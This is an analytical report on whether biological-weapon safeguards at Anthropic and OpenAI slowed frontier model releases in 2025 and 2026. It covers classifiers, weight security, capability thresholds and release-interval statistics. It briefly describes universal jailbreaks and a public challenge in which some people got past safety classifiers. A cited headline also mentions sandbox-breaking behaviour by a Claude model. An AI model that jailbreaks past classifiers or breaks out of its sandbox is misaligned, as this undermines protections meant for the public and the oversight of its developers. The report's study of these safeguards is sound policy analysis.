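# Did biological safeguards slow frontier AI releases? Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

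## Which biological safeguards became the default in 2025, and how would a slowdown show?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it comes out. Today's frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Some of the strongest are Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT.

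Both companies have voluntary policies on the worst harm their models might do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic describes its early commitments as "if-then" rules: if a model exceeds a certain level of dangerous capability, it must have stricter safeguards. A designation is the developer's formal decision that a model has reached such a level, or might have, and must get the matching safeguards. Both companies made their first designations for biological weapons between May and August 2025, and they have kept the safeguards on nearly every top model since.

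Biological safeguards would plausibly slow releases because they take time to build and test. If a company's policy forbids launching without them, unfinished safeguards can delay a finished model. Release dates are part of the evidence for whether that happened, but they are easy to misread.

### Why developers worry about biology

Making a biological weapon is difficult mostly because of the know-how it requires. Anthropic's account of its first ASL-3 designation, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the work as requiring a lot of knowledge and skill, being prone to failure, and often stalling at one or more bottleneck steps. A model that has absorbed the scientific literature and can troubleshoot a failed experiment might help a beginner get past those steps. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter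 Safeguards at Anthropic* that someone could try to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. He said most other things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID killed millions.

Both companies assume that useful help of this kind takes a long time to extract. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the document on capabilities and risks published with the model, also expects an attacker to probe for weeks or months.

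Because of this assumption, the safeguards mainly target universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and a universal one keeps working on question after question, as a months-long project would need. The safeguards make no serious attempt to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic admits that the assumption could be wrong. A novice might get a good plan from a model in one sitting and carry it out without further help, and the safeguards offer less protection against that.

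### What ASL-3 requires

Anthropic calls this capability CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. The corresponding safeguards are called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its files against opportunistic theft.

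ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which covers what users can get out of the model, and a security standard, which covers theft. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic must show that its measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Seven criteria require the company to map the threats, defend in several layers, attack its own defences, fix breaches quickly, monitor how the system performs, set rules for trusted users, and ensure that all of this also holds where another company hosts the model.

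The central layer is a set of classifiers, separate models that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To build them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly fine, and permissible but close to the threat. It generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, though CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Slower, more thorough monitors look for jailbreaks after the fact. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them. It estimates that it can often adjust the classifiers against a new attack in one to ten days, but that a deeper flaw might take weeks or months. Customers with a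 legitimate need can get an exemption from the classifiers once Anthropic has vetted them.

Anthropic tested earlier classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, in a public challenge with eight forbidden questions. Of 339 people who got an answer to the first question, four got answers to all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours each on average. The result applies only loosely to the classifiers that went into production, which were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic's reading of its own standard is more relevant to the pace of releases. It takes "robust" to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and it rejects the stricter reading that safeguards must work every time. A company can have significant obstacles ready by a launch date. Under the stricter reading, Claude Opus 4 might not have been released at all, because nobody knows how to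 build a classifier that never fails.

The security standard protects the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals them can run the model on other computers without the classifiers. The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and broad, untargeted state hacking, but not state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. The company added more than 100 controls. An employee needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic has also begun to cap the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. The files are so large that, under a low enough cap, copying them out would take a long time and show up as unusual traffic.

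On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model the standard applied to, Anthropic narrowed the standard. It no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state; previously, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the CBRN-3 danger involves large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

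### What High treatment requires

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This threshold is similar to CBRN-3, since both depend on what a beginner could do with a model's help. OpenAI also decided to guard against models helping experts to create, modify and deploy known biological threats.

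OpenAI trains the model to refuse every request for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable instructions on dual-use topics, meaning biology that can serve both medicine and weapons. It also monitors text in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines where the text falls in OpenAI's list of biological threats, and so whether the user may see it. In tests, the first tier caught 96% of biology-related content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second tier caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, and roughly a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI chose this balance because it would rather block some legitimate biology than let dangerous material through.

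OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for users who seem to be seeking a biological weapon. It bans their accounts and in extreme cases may tell the police. Because a patient attacker needs weeks, a ban in the first week could end the attempt even if the monitors missed some early answers. Finally, OpenAI protects the model weights by limiting access and outgoing data, much as Anthropic does, though it describes its controls more briefly.

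Before launch, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has to find that this set of safeguards "sufficiently minimizes" the risk. If treating a model as High capability ever delays the release of a finished model, this review is the obvious place for the delay to occur.

### The first designations were precautionary

Neither company claimed in 2025 that its model could enable a novice to make a weapon. Anthropic's launch announcement said its policy requires stronger protection when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on stand-in tests for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Kaplan told Perrigo, "We at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out." Anthropic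 was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model, and it kept the option of returning to ASL-2.

Anthropic had also decided, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then, partly to get practice. The designation covered only that model. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, did not come near the threshold.

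OpenAI's first case was ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of the High capability. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small gains, none alarming alone, could add up to crossing it. The outside evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. The agent answered four, against an average of 1.5 for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. On tasks that did not require combining many sources, it did about as well as o3.

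OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, as still on the cusp of High capability. OpenAI treated it as High mainly for "organizational readiness", because later updates might be stronger. SecureBio tested a version without the usual refusals and found it broadly similar in biological capability to its predecessor, o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High.

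| Release date | Model | Treatment | Developer's stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Anthropic could not rule out the need |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | No definitive evidence, but small gains were adding up |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 thinking | High | On the cusp; readiness for stronger updates |

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) confirms the first of these dates, 22 May, when Anthropic announced the protections.

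The companies had some say over when they made the designation, which affects any comparison of before and after. A developer that can choose the date will tend to choose one when its safeguards are ready. The preparation then falls in the months before the designation, so a count of later releases would miss it.

### Known and novel weapons: CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the thresholds now have different names and somewhat different contents. System cards for the newer Claude models use the labels CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes CB-1 as the production of known weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary drawn from the card for Claude Opus 4.8, links CB-2 to novel weapons. The full definitions are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),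 which took effect on 8 July 2026.

CB-1 is CBRN-3 with a few changes. Both thresholds concern someone with perhaps an undergraduate science degree, but CB-1 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and the chemical or biological weapon must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for models that cross CB-1, so a model that already ships under ASL-3 needs no new kind of safeguard when it does. The notes on Claude Mythos Preview list the threshold as "likely crossed". If they report the card accurately, Anthropic's judgment, which began as a precaution, was by then closer to a finding.

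CB-2 concerns a different attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that wants to create something new and at least as destructive as COVID-19. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for that specialist all the way from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic added a rough forerunner in March 2025, a threshold about helping moderately resourced state programmes. The current wording dates from May 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the previous version referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification, though on its face replacing an expert is a higher bar than assisting one.

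CB-2's requirements also differ from those the 2025 policy planned for more dangerous models. Under that policy, the next step was ASL-4, a stricter level of protection, and Anthropic had to determine that Claude Opus 4 did not need it before releasing the model under ASL-3. Under version 3.4, when a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic applies protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It also commits to identifying the most worrying routes to such a weapon and sharing recommendations on them with policymakers. The ASL levels are now mostly names for existing safeguards, because Anthropic came to find fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Widening a classifier's coverage is probably less work than building a new level of protection from nothing, though it could still take time.

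### What to count

A model counts as released on the first day ordinary customers can use it, either through a subscription or through the API, which programmers use to build the model into their own software. Announcements, previews for chosen partners, and models that stay inside the company do not count. Any gap between a model's announcement and its release is still worth noting separately, because limiting access is one way to hold a model back. Two models released on the same day count as one release.

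Flagship releases can be counted in two ways, with very different results. A count of the flagship line includes only models in a developer's top series, which at Anthropic is Opus. A count of any flagship includes every model that was the developer's most capable on general sale when it came out. Anthropic released no new Opus for more than a year before Claude Opus 4, but it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that time, and each was its best model when it came out. The first count therefore makes Anthropic look nearly inactive in the period before ASL-3, and almost any later record would look like an acceleration. Neither count is wrong, so each result has to be labelled with the count used. High treatment began with ChatGPT agent, but the flagship counts for OpenAI leave it out because OpenAI's own list of successors goes from o3 directly to gpt-5-thinking.

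Upgrades raise a similar problem, because a developer can keep its releases close together by shipping smaller steps, such as a version 4.1 instead of waiting for a 5. Outsiders seldom know how much new training went into a model, so this report has to rely on the developer's numbering, counting a new leading number as a new generation and anything less as an upgrade. If the intervals between releases hold steady when upgrades are included but lengthen when only generations count, upgrades may be hiding a slowdown, or the company may simply have changed how it markets its models.

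The baseline covers releases from the start of 2024 up to the first designation, a period about as long as the one since. The interval that ends with the first designated model belongs to neither period, because the company was preparing its safeguards during that time and had not yet released anything under them. A one-off delay would be most likely to appear in that interval.

These rules leave only a handful of intervals on each side, so the typical value is the median, the middle interval when they are ordered by length. For intervals of 40, 60, 60, 70 and 270 days, the mean is 100, which is not close to any of them, while the median is 60. The median hides the 270-day interval, which might be the delay that matters, so the longest interval and the number of intervals need to appear beside it. With so few cases, a difference of a week or two between medians is not evidence of a real difference.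 The median excludes the time since the latest release because that interval is unfinished. If it is already longer than the median, that needs to be reported too, or readers would miss a slowdown at the end of the record.

### Intervals and lags

Even if every date is right and the intervals between releases have not changed, the safeguards may have delayed releases considerably, because those intervals don't measure release lag, the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

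A hypothetical developer finishes models on days 0, 60 and 120 and, with no safeguards to add, releases each one immediately. If every model needs a 20-day safeguard step, the releases move to days 20, 80 and 140. Each model is released 20 days late, but the intervals between releases are still 60 days. If the step begins with the second model instead, the releases fall on days 0, 80 and 140. The first interval is then 80 days and the second is 60, even though the third model is also 20 days late.

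A longer step can increase the time between releases. Suppose the step takes 75 days and only one model can go through it at a time, perhaps because a single team does all the testing. The first model comes out on day 75. The second, finished on day 60, waits until day 75 for the team and comes out on day 150. The third waits 30 days and comes out on day 225. Releases are now 75 days apart because each model has to wait for the previous one to finish the step, and each model's total delay is 15 days longer than the last.

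| Safeguard step | Release days | Intervals | Lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 60, 120 | 60, 60 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 20 days, every model | 20, 80, 140 | 60, 60 | 20, 20, 20 |
| 20 days, from the second model | 0, 80, 140 | 80, 60 | 0, 20, 20 |
| 75 days, one model at a time | 75, 150, 225 | 75, 75 | 75, 90, 105 |

The intervals in the last row are longer because models queue for the 75-day step. With enough staff to take two models through it at once, the releases would fall on days 75, 135 and 195, and the intervals would be 60 days again despite the 75-day lag.

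All of these cases follow from one identity:

*interval between two releases = interval between finishing the two models + change in the lag*

A constant lag between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't change the interval between releases, so steady intervals don't prove that safeguards took no time, or even that the lag was steady. If a developer speeds up to finish a model every 50 days, but its lag grows by 10 days each time, it will still release one every 60 days. Intervals can also lengthen when the safeguards are ready, because training went badly or chips arrived late. Even a perfect record of lags would miss the delay caused when researchers build classifiers instead of training the next model, because that model is finished later but its lag looks normal.

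Knowing when each model was ready would help separate these cases, but developers rarely publish that date. SecureBio's results in the GPT-5 card include a version of gpt-5-thinking labelled 13 July, 25 days before the launch. If the label gives the version's date, OpenAI had something close to the final model by then. Only OpenAI could say how many of those days went to biological safeguards and how many went to other tests and the product around the model.

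## Did Anthropic release models more slowly under ASL-3?

Anthropic did not release models more slowly under ASL-3. It released new flagships about twice as often after Claude Opus 4 as before it. The size of the increase depends a lot on how releases are counted, and some counting rules leave nothing from before ASL-3 to compare with. Anthropic released new generations, as opposed to upgrades, at about the same pace as before.

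### The release dates

Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists the release month and safeguards for every model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 5.5 except Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the exact dates come from other sources. AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reprints the 4 March 2024 announcement releasing Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* dates that model's release to 20 June 2024, and Willison's *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) covered the upgraded version on its launch day, 22 October. Wikipedia's *Claude* gives the exact dates of three releases in autumn 2025.

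In June 2026 Anthropic added a model line above Opus, called Fable. It offers the same models to vetted organisations with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos. The dates for the first two Fable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reports that Opus 5.5 launched on 22 September, and NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November.

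| Date | Model | Safeguard level | Days since last flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (with Claude 3 Sonnet) | ASL-2 | start of count |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ASL-2 | 108 |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | ASL-2 | 124 |
| 24 February 2025* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-2 | 125 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | 87 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | **ASL-2** | not a flagship |
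| 5 August 2025* | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | 75 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | 55 |
| 15 October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | **ASL-2** | not a flagship |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026* | Claude Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 | 73 |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | not a flagship |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | limited access |
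| 16 April 2026* | Claude Opus 4.7 | CB-1 | 70 |
| 28 May 2026* | Claude Opus 4.8 | CB-1 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Mythos 5: limited access) | CB-1 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | CB-1 | not a flagship |
| 24 July 2026* | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 | not a flagship |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Mythos 5.1: limited access) | CB-1 | 84 |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | 21 |
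| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1 | not a flagship |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | CB-1 | not a flagship |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2: limited access) | biology classifiers, level not stated | 48 |

*Anthropic's hub does not give the day. It confirms the month for all of these models except Opus 4.1, for which it gives no date.*

The table leaves out the small Haiku models of 2024. Models marked CB-1 keep at least the ASL-3 protections. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes classifiers for Fable 5.2 that block most biology research tasks, but it gives no formal level for the model.

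Six of the release days are uncertain, but this hardly affects the main comparison. For any days within the months in the table, every interval between flagships after Opus 4 is shorter than every interval in the earlier period. Even if Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on the last day of August 2025 instead of the 5th, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the first day of February instead of the 24th, the longest interval after Opus 4 would be 101 days and the shortest in the earlier period would be 102.

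### Counting every flagship

The three baseline intervals were 108, 124 and 125 days, with a median of 124. After Opus 4, Anthropic released its next ten flagships at intervals of 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 21 and 48 days. The median of these ten is 55.5 days and the longest is 84, so every interval under the heightened safeguards was shorter than the shortest baseline interval.

The difference is well beyond the week or two that chance could produce with so few cases. If the thirteen intervals fell in random order, the three longest would all land in the earlier period about one time in 286. This calculation treats the intervals as independent, which isn't quite true, because a late model can shorten the wait for the next.

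The count depends partly on judgment about which models were flagships. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly qualifies, although it came from the middle of Anthropic's range. Anthropic said it outperformed Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of tests, and Epoch AI ranks it first among the 60 models it tracked at the time. Its October 2024 upgrade is more debatable. Excluding the upgrade would merge intervals of 124 and 125 days into one of 249 days, making the earlier period look even slower.

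Three later cases are harder:

- **Sonnet 4.5** was Anthropic's "best model for complex agents and coding", in the hub's description. Yet the company also decided that it did not meet the policy's test of being "notably more capable", and it came from the cheaper line.
- **Opus 5** stays out because Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5.
- **Opus 5.5** is in because the hub calls it the most capable general release to date. At launch Anthropic put it more modestly, at least as The Straits Times reported it: Opus 5.5 came close to the flagship and matched Fable on most tasks for less money.

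Removing both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5.5 makes the speed-up smaller, but it is still large. This leaves eight intervals after Opus 4, with a median of 71.5 days. The longest is 111 days, slightly more than the shortest interval before ASL-3.

Customers had Fable 5 for only three days before a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It counts as released on 9 June because ordinary customers could use it that day. If it were left out, Opus 5 would count as a flagship and the intervals of 12 and 84 days would become 57 and 39, so the longest wait after Opus 4 would be 75 days.

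The interval since Fable 5.2 is too short to suggest a slowdown. Anthropic's *Articles* runs to 17 November 2026, only eight days after Fable 5.2, and announces no newer model.

### Counting by product line

Companies advertise their models in lines, and a reader who follows only one line sees a rather different record.

| Counting rule | Intervals before ASL-3 | Interval ending with Opus 4 | Intervals after Opus 4 | Median after |
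|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagship | 108, 124, 125 | 87 | 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 21, 48 | 55.5 |
| Every flagship except Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5.5 | 108, 124, 125 | 87 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 71.5 |
| Opus line | none | 444 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 70 |
| Fable line | none | none | 84, 69 | 76.5 |

Opus releases appear to have become six times as frequent under ASL-3, though I would not expect anyone to attribute the increase to ASL-3. The only earlier interval is the 444 days from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4. Opus 4 was the first model with the new safeguards, so that interval is not a true baseline.

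Anthropic had planned another Opus between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, but did not release it. When it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". By October, Willison suspected that the company had cancelled it. Biological safeguards are an unlikely reason, because Anthropic kept both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ASL-2 and says its early work on ASL-3 was preparation for the models that would come after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

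The intervals between Opus releases are more useful for looking at change within the ASL-3 period. The first three were 75, 111 and 73 days, and the last four were shorter, at 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. A backlog of safeguard work would have tended to lengthen them. By 17 November 2026, Opus 5.5 had been out for 56 days, still less than the median interval.

The Fable line's two intervals are a little longer than the typical gap between flagships, but we can't tell from them whether heightened biological safeguards slowed releases, because Anthropic has never sold a Fable model without those safeguards.

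Of Anthropic's model lines, Sonnet best supports the idea of a slowdown. Anthropic released Sonnet models under ASL-2 through Sonnet 4 and under ASL-3 from Sonnet 4.5. The four intervals between releases up to Sonnet 4 average 111 days. Sonnet 4.5 came after 130 days, longer than any of those intervals. Anthropic's hub gives only the release months for the next three Sonnet models, so their intervals average between 112 and 122 days, depending on the exact dates. At best, the line kept its old pace, but each release may have taken a week or so longer.

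I think Sonnet releases probably slowed because Sonnet was no longer Anthropic's main flagship line, though the safeguards may have added some delay. Opus models carried the same biological safeguards and came out about every 70 days, so the safeguards did not impose a four-month cycle. The gap between the small Haiku models also stayed at about a year. Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October 2025 after tests ruled out the need for ASL-3, and released Haiku 5.5 with CB-1 safeguards in October 2026.

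### The interval before Opus 4

If building the safeguards caused a one-time delay, it should appear between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. That interval was 87 days, the shortest of the four since Claude 3. Any February release date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would put it between 83 and 110 days. The start of ASL-3 therefore left no visible gap in the release schedule, even though Anthropic was also launching a new generation of models.

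Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, so the policy allowed Anthropic to release it alone while finishing the safeguards for Opus 4. The company had staggered launches before, releasing Claude 3 Haiku after the two larger Claude 3 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by itself. But it released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day in May 2025. Either the safeguards did not delay Opus 4 for long, or Anthropic held Sonnet 4 back to launch the two together.

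According to Anthropic's hub, Opus 4's training data ran to March 2025, so Anthropic cannot have finished the model before then. Any delay had to fit within the 82 days from 1 March to the launch, along with the remaining training and all the testing. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes agreed to help plan terrorist attacks, and Anthropic reports that it largely fixed this and other faults through several rounds of further training. Some of that work probably fell within the 82 days. ASL-3 could have delayed the launch by a few weeks, but the finished model cannot have waited several months.

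### New generations and upgrades

Counting only models with a new first version number removes most of the speed-up. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 to Opus 4 and 383 days to get from Opus 4 to Fable 5. It released three upgraded flagships in the first interval and six in the second, so the extra launches were upgrades. One interval before ASL-3 and one after it are too few to show much about the pace of new generations, except that the second interval was not longer than the first.

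Version numbers are partly marketing. On its hub, Anthropic calls Opus 4.1 an incremental improvement on Opus 4 but says it found Opus 4.7 "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, though both version numbers rose by 0.1.

Knowledge cutoffs provide a second, rough check on which releases were upgrades. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date up to which its knowledge of the world is reliable, so a later cutoff means that Anthropic trained the model on more recent data. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists the same April 2024 cutoff for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the original, which supports treating the newer model as an upgrade. Opus 4.6 likewise has the same cutoff as Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.8 has the same cutoff as Opus 4.7.

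The next table lists the first Opus or Sonnet model with each new training-data cutoff. The last column gives the time from the first day of the cutoff month to the release. A model cannot be finished before its training data exists, so this time is an upper bound on the release lag. The actual lag is usually a good deal shorter because training takes up much of that time.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Level | Days since last new cutoff | Ceiling on release lag |
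|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | ASL-2 | 108 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | ASL-2 | 249 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4 | January 2025 | ASL-3 | 87 | 141 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | ASL-3 | 186 | 207 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | CB-1 | 143 | 105 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | CB-1 | 99 | 84 |

Before ASL-3, the intervals between releases of models with more recent knowledge were 108 and 249 days. After Opus 4 came out, they were 186, 143 and 99 days. These ranges overlap, and five intervals are too few to distinguish a modest speed-up from no change. They don't support the suspicion that frequent small upgrades hid a slowdown in bigger ones.

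The method misses some large jumps in capability. Fable 5 has the same January 2026 cutoff as Opus 4.7, yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, a bigger jump than its other recent releases. Cutoffs can also understate how recent the training data is. Sonnet 4.5, like Opus 4, has reliable knowledge only to January 2025, but its public training data ran to July 2025.

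A hidden delay could have been longest for Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months after the start of its cutoff month. For Opus 4, the ceiling falls from 141 days to 82 if the count starts from the end of its training data in March. Opus 5 had at most 84 days for any remaining training, testing and safeguard work, about as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had under the lower standard two years earlier.

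## Did OpenAI release models more slowly under High treatment?

OpenAI did not release models more slowly under High treatment by most ways of counting, but the evidence that it sped up is weaker than for Anthropic. The median interval between its main flagships was 75 days after GPT-5, compared with 84 to 122 days before, depending on which models count. At the low end of that range, the difference is only nine days, which is too small to mean much. Counting only new generations can make OpenAI look slower, depending on how one reads its version numbers.

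### The release dates

OpenAI's top models before GPT-5 were o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. The table starts with the preview of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists the dated API versions of o3 and GPT-5, and OpenAI's releases page gives dates for the smaller models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the date for GPT-6 Astra.

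| Date | Model | High treatment in biology | Days since last main flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | no | start of count |
| 5 December 2024 (API: 17 December) | o1 | no | 84 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | no | 132 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | yes, as a precaution | a product, not counted |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | yes, as a precaution (thinking model) | 113 |
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | yes* | not a main flagship |
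| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | yes* | 97 |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | yes* | not a main flagship |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | yes* | 29 |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | yes* | not a main flagship |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | yes* | not a main flagship |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | yes* | 84 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | yes* | 49 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (with Terra and Luna) | yes, all three | 77 |
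| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | yes* | 56 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | yes* | not main flagships |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | yes* | not a main flagship |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | yes* | not a main flagship |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (with GPT-6.2 Sol) | yes, after new tests | 75 |

*\*Inferred, because OpenAI gave High treatment to models released both before and after these.*

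OpenAI released o1 to ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December 2024 and put it in the API on 17 December. The intervals here use the first date because ordinary customers could use the model from then on. Using the API date would change the first two intervals from 84 and 132 days to 96 and 120, and leave the median unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to date. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and the API over the following days, so a strict reading of the counting rule would put the release slightly later. By 22 September, OpenAI was recommending Astra for customers' most demanding projects in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. If the release date is anywhere from 3 to 22 September, the median after GPT-5 is between 66 and 75 days.

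### How OpenAI justified High treatment

OpenAI cited ChatGPT agent, which had received High treatment three weeks earlier, as the precedent for treating gpt-5-thinking the same way. It also gave reasons specific to the new model, but it had already decided how to act when the evidence was unclear.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was applying High treatment to all three GPT-5.6 models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Anthropic had been able to release smaller models such as Haiku 4.5 under its lower standard, but OpenAI could not exempt GPT-5.6 Luna from the safeguards in the same way.

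Some later releases reused earlier work. When OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models in August, it assessed them again and applied the same safeguards as before. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the document for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

OpenAI made a new case for classifying GPT-6.2 as High. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for High biological capability and for Critical, the level above it. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models "meet" the High threshold. With GPT-5, OpenAI had said only that it was treating the model as though it did. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability from earlier models, so no obvious leap explains the firmer wording.

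### Intervals between flagships

The seven intervals after GPT-5 were 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, with a median of 75. The two intervals in the reasoning series before GPT-5 were 84 and 132 days, with a median of 108. Neither period includes the 113 days from o3 to GPT-5.

OpenAI took 216 days to get from o1-preview to o3, an average of 108 days per release, and 467 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of 67 days per release. An error in the date of a release in between, such as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, wouldn't change the average, because it would lengthen one interval and shorten the other by the same amount.

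Still, two intervals are too few for a good baseline. If all nine intervals had fallen in random order, the first two would have totaled at least 216 days about one time in 12, whereas the equivalent chance for Anthropic was one in 286. The dates are reasonable evidence against a large slowdown but only weak evidence of a speed-up.

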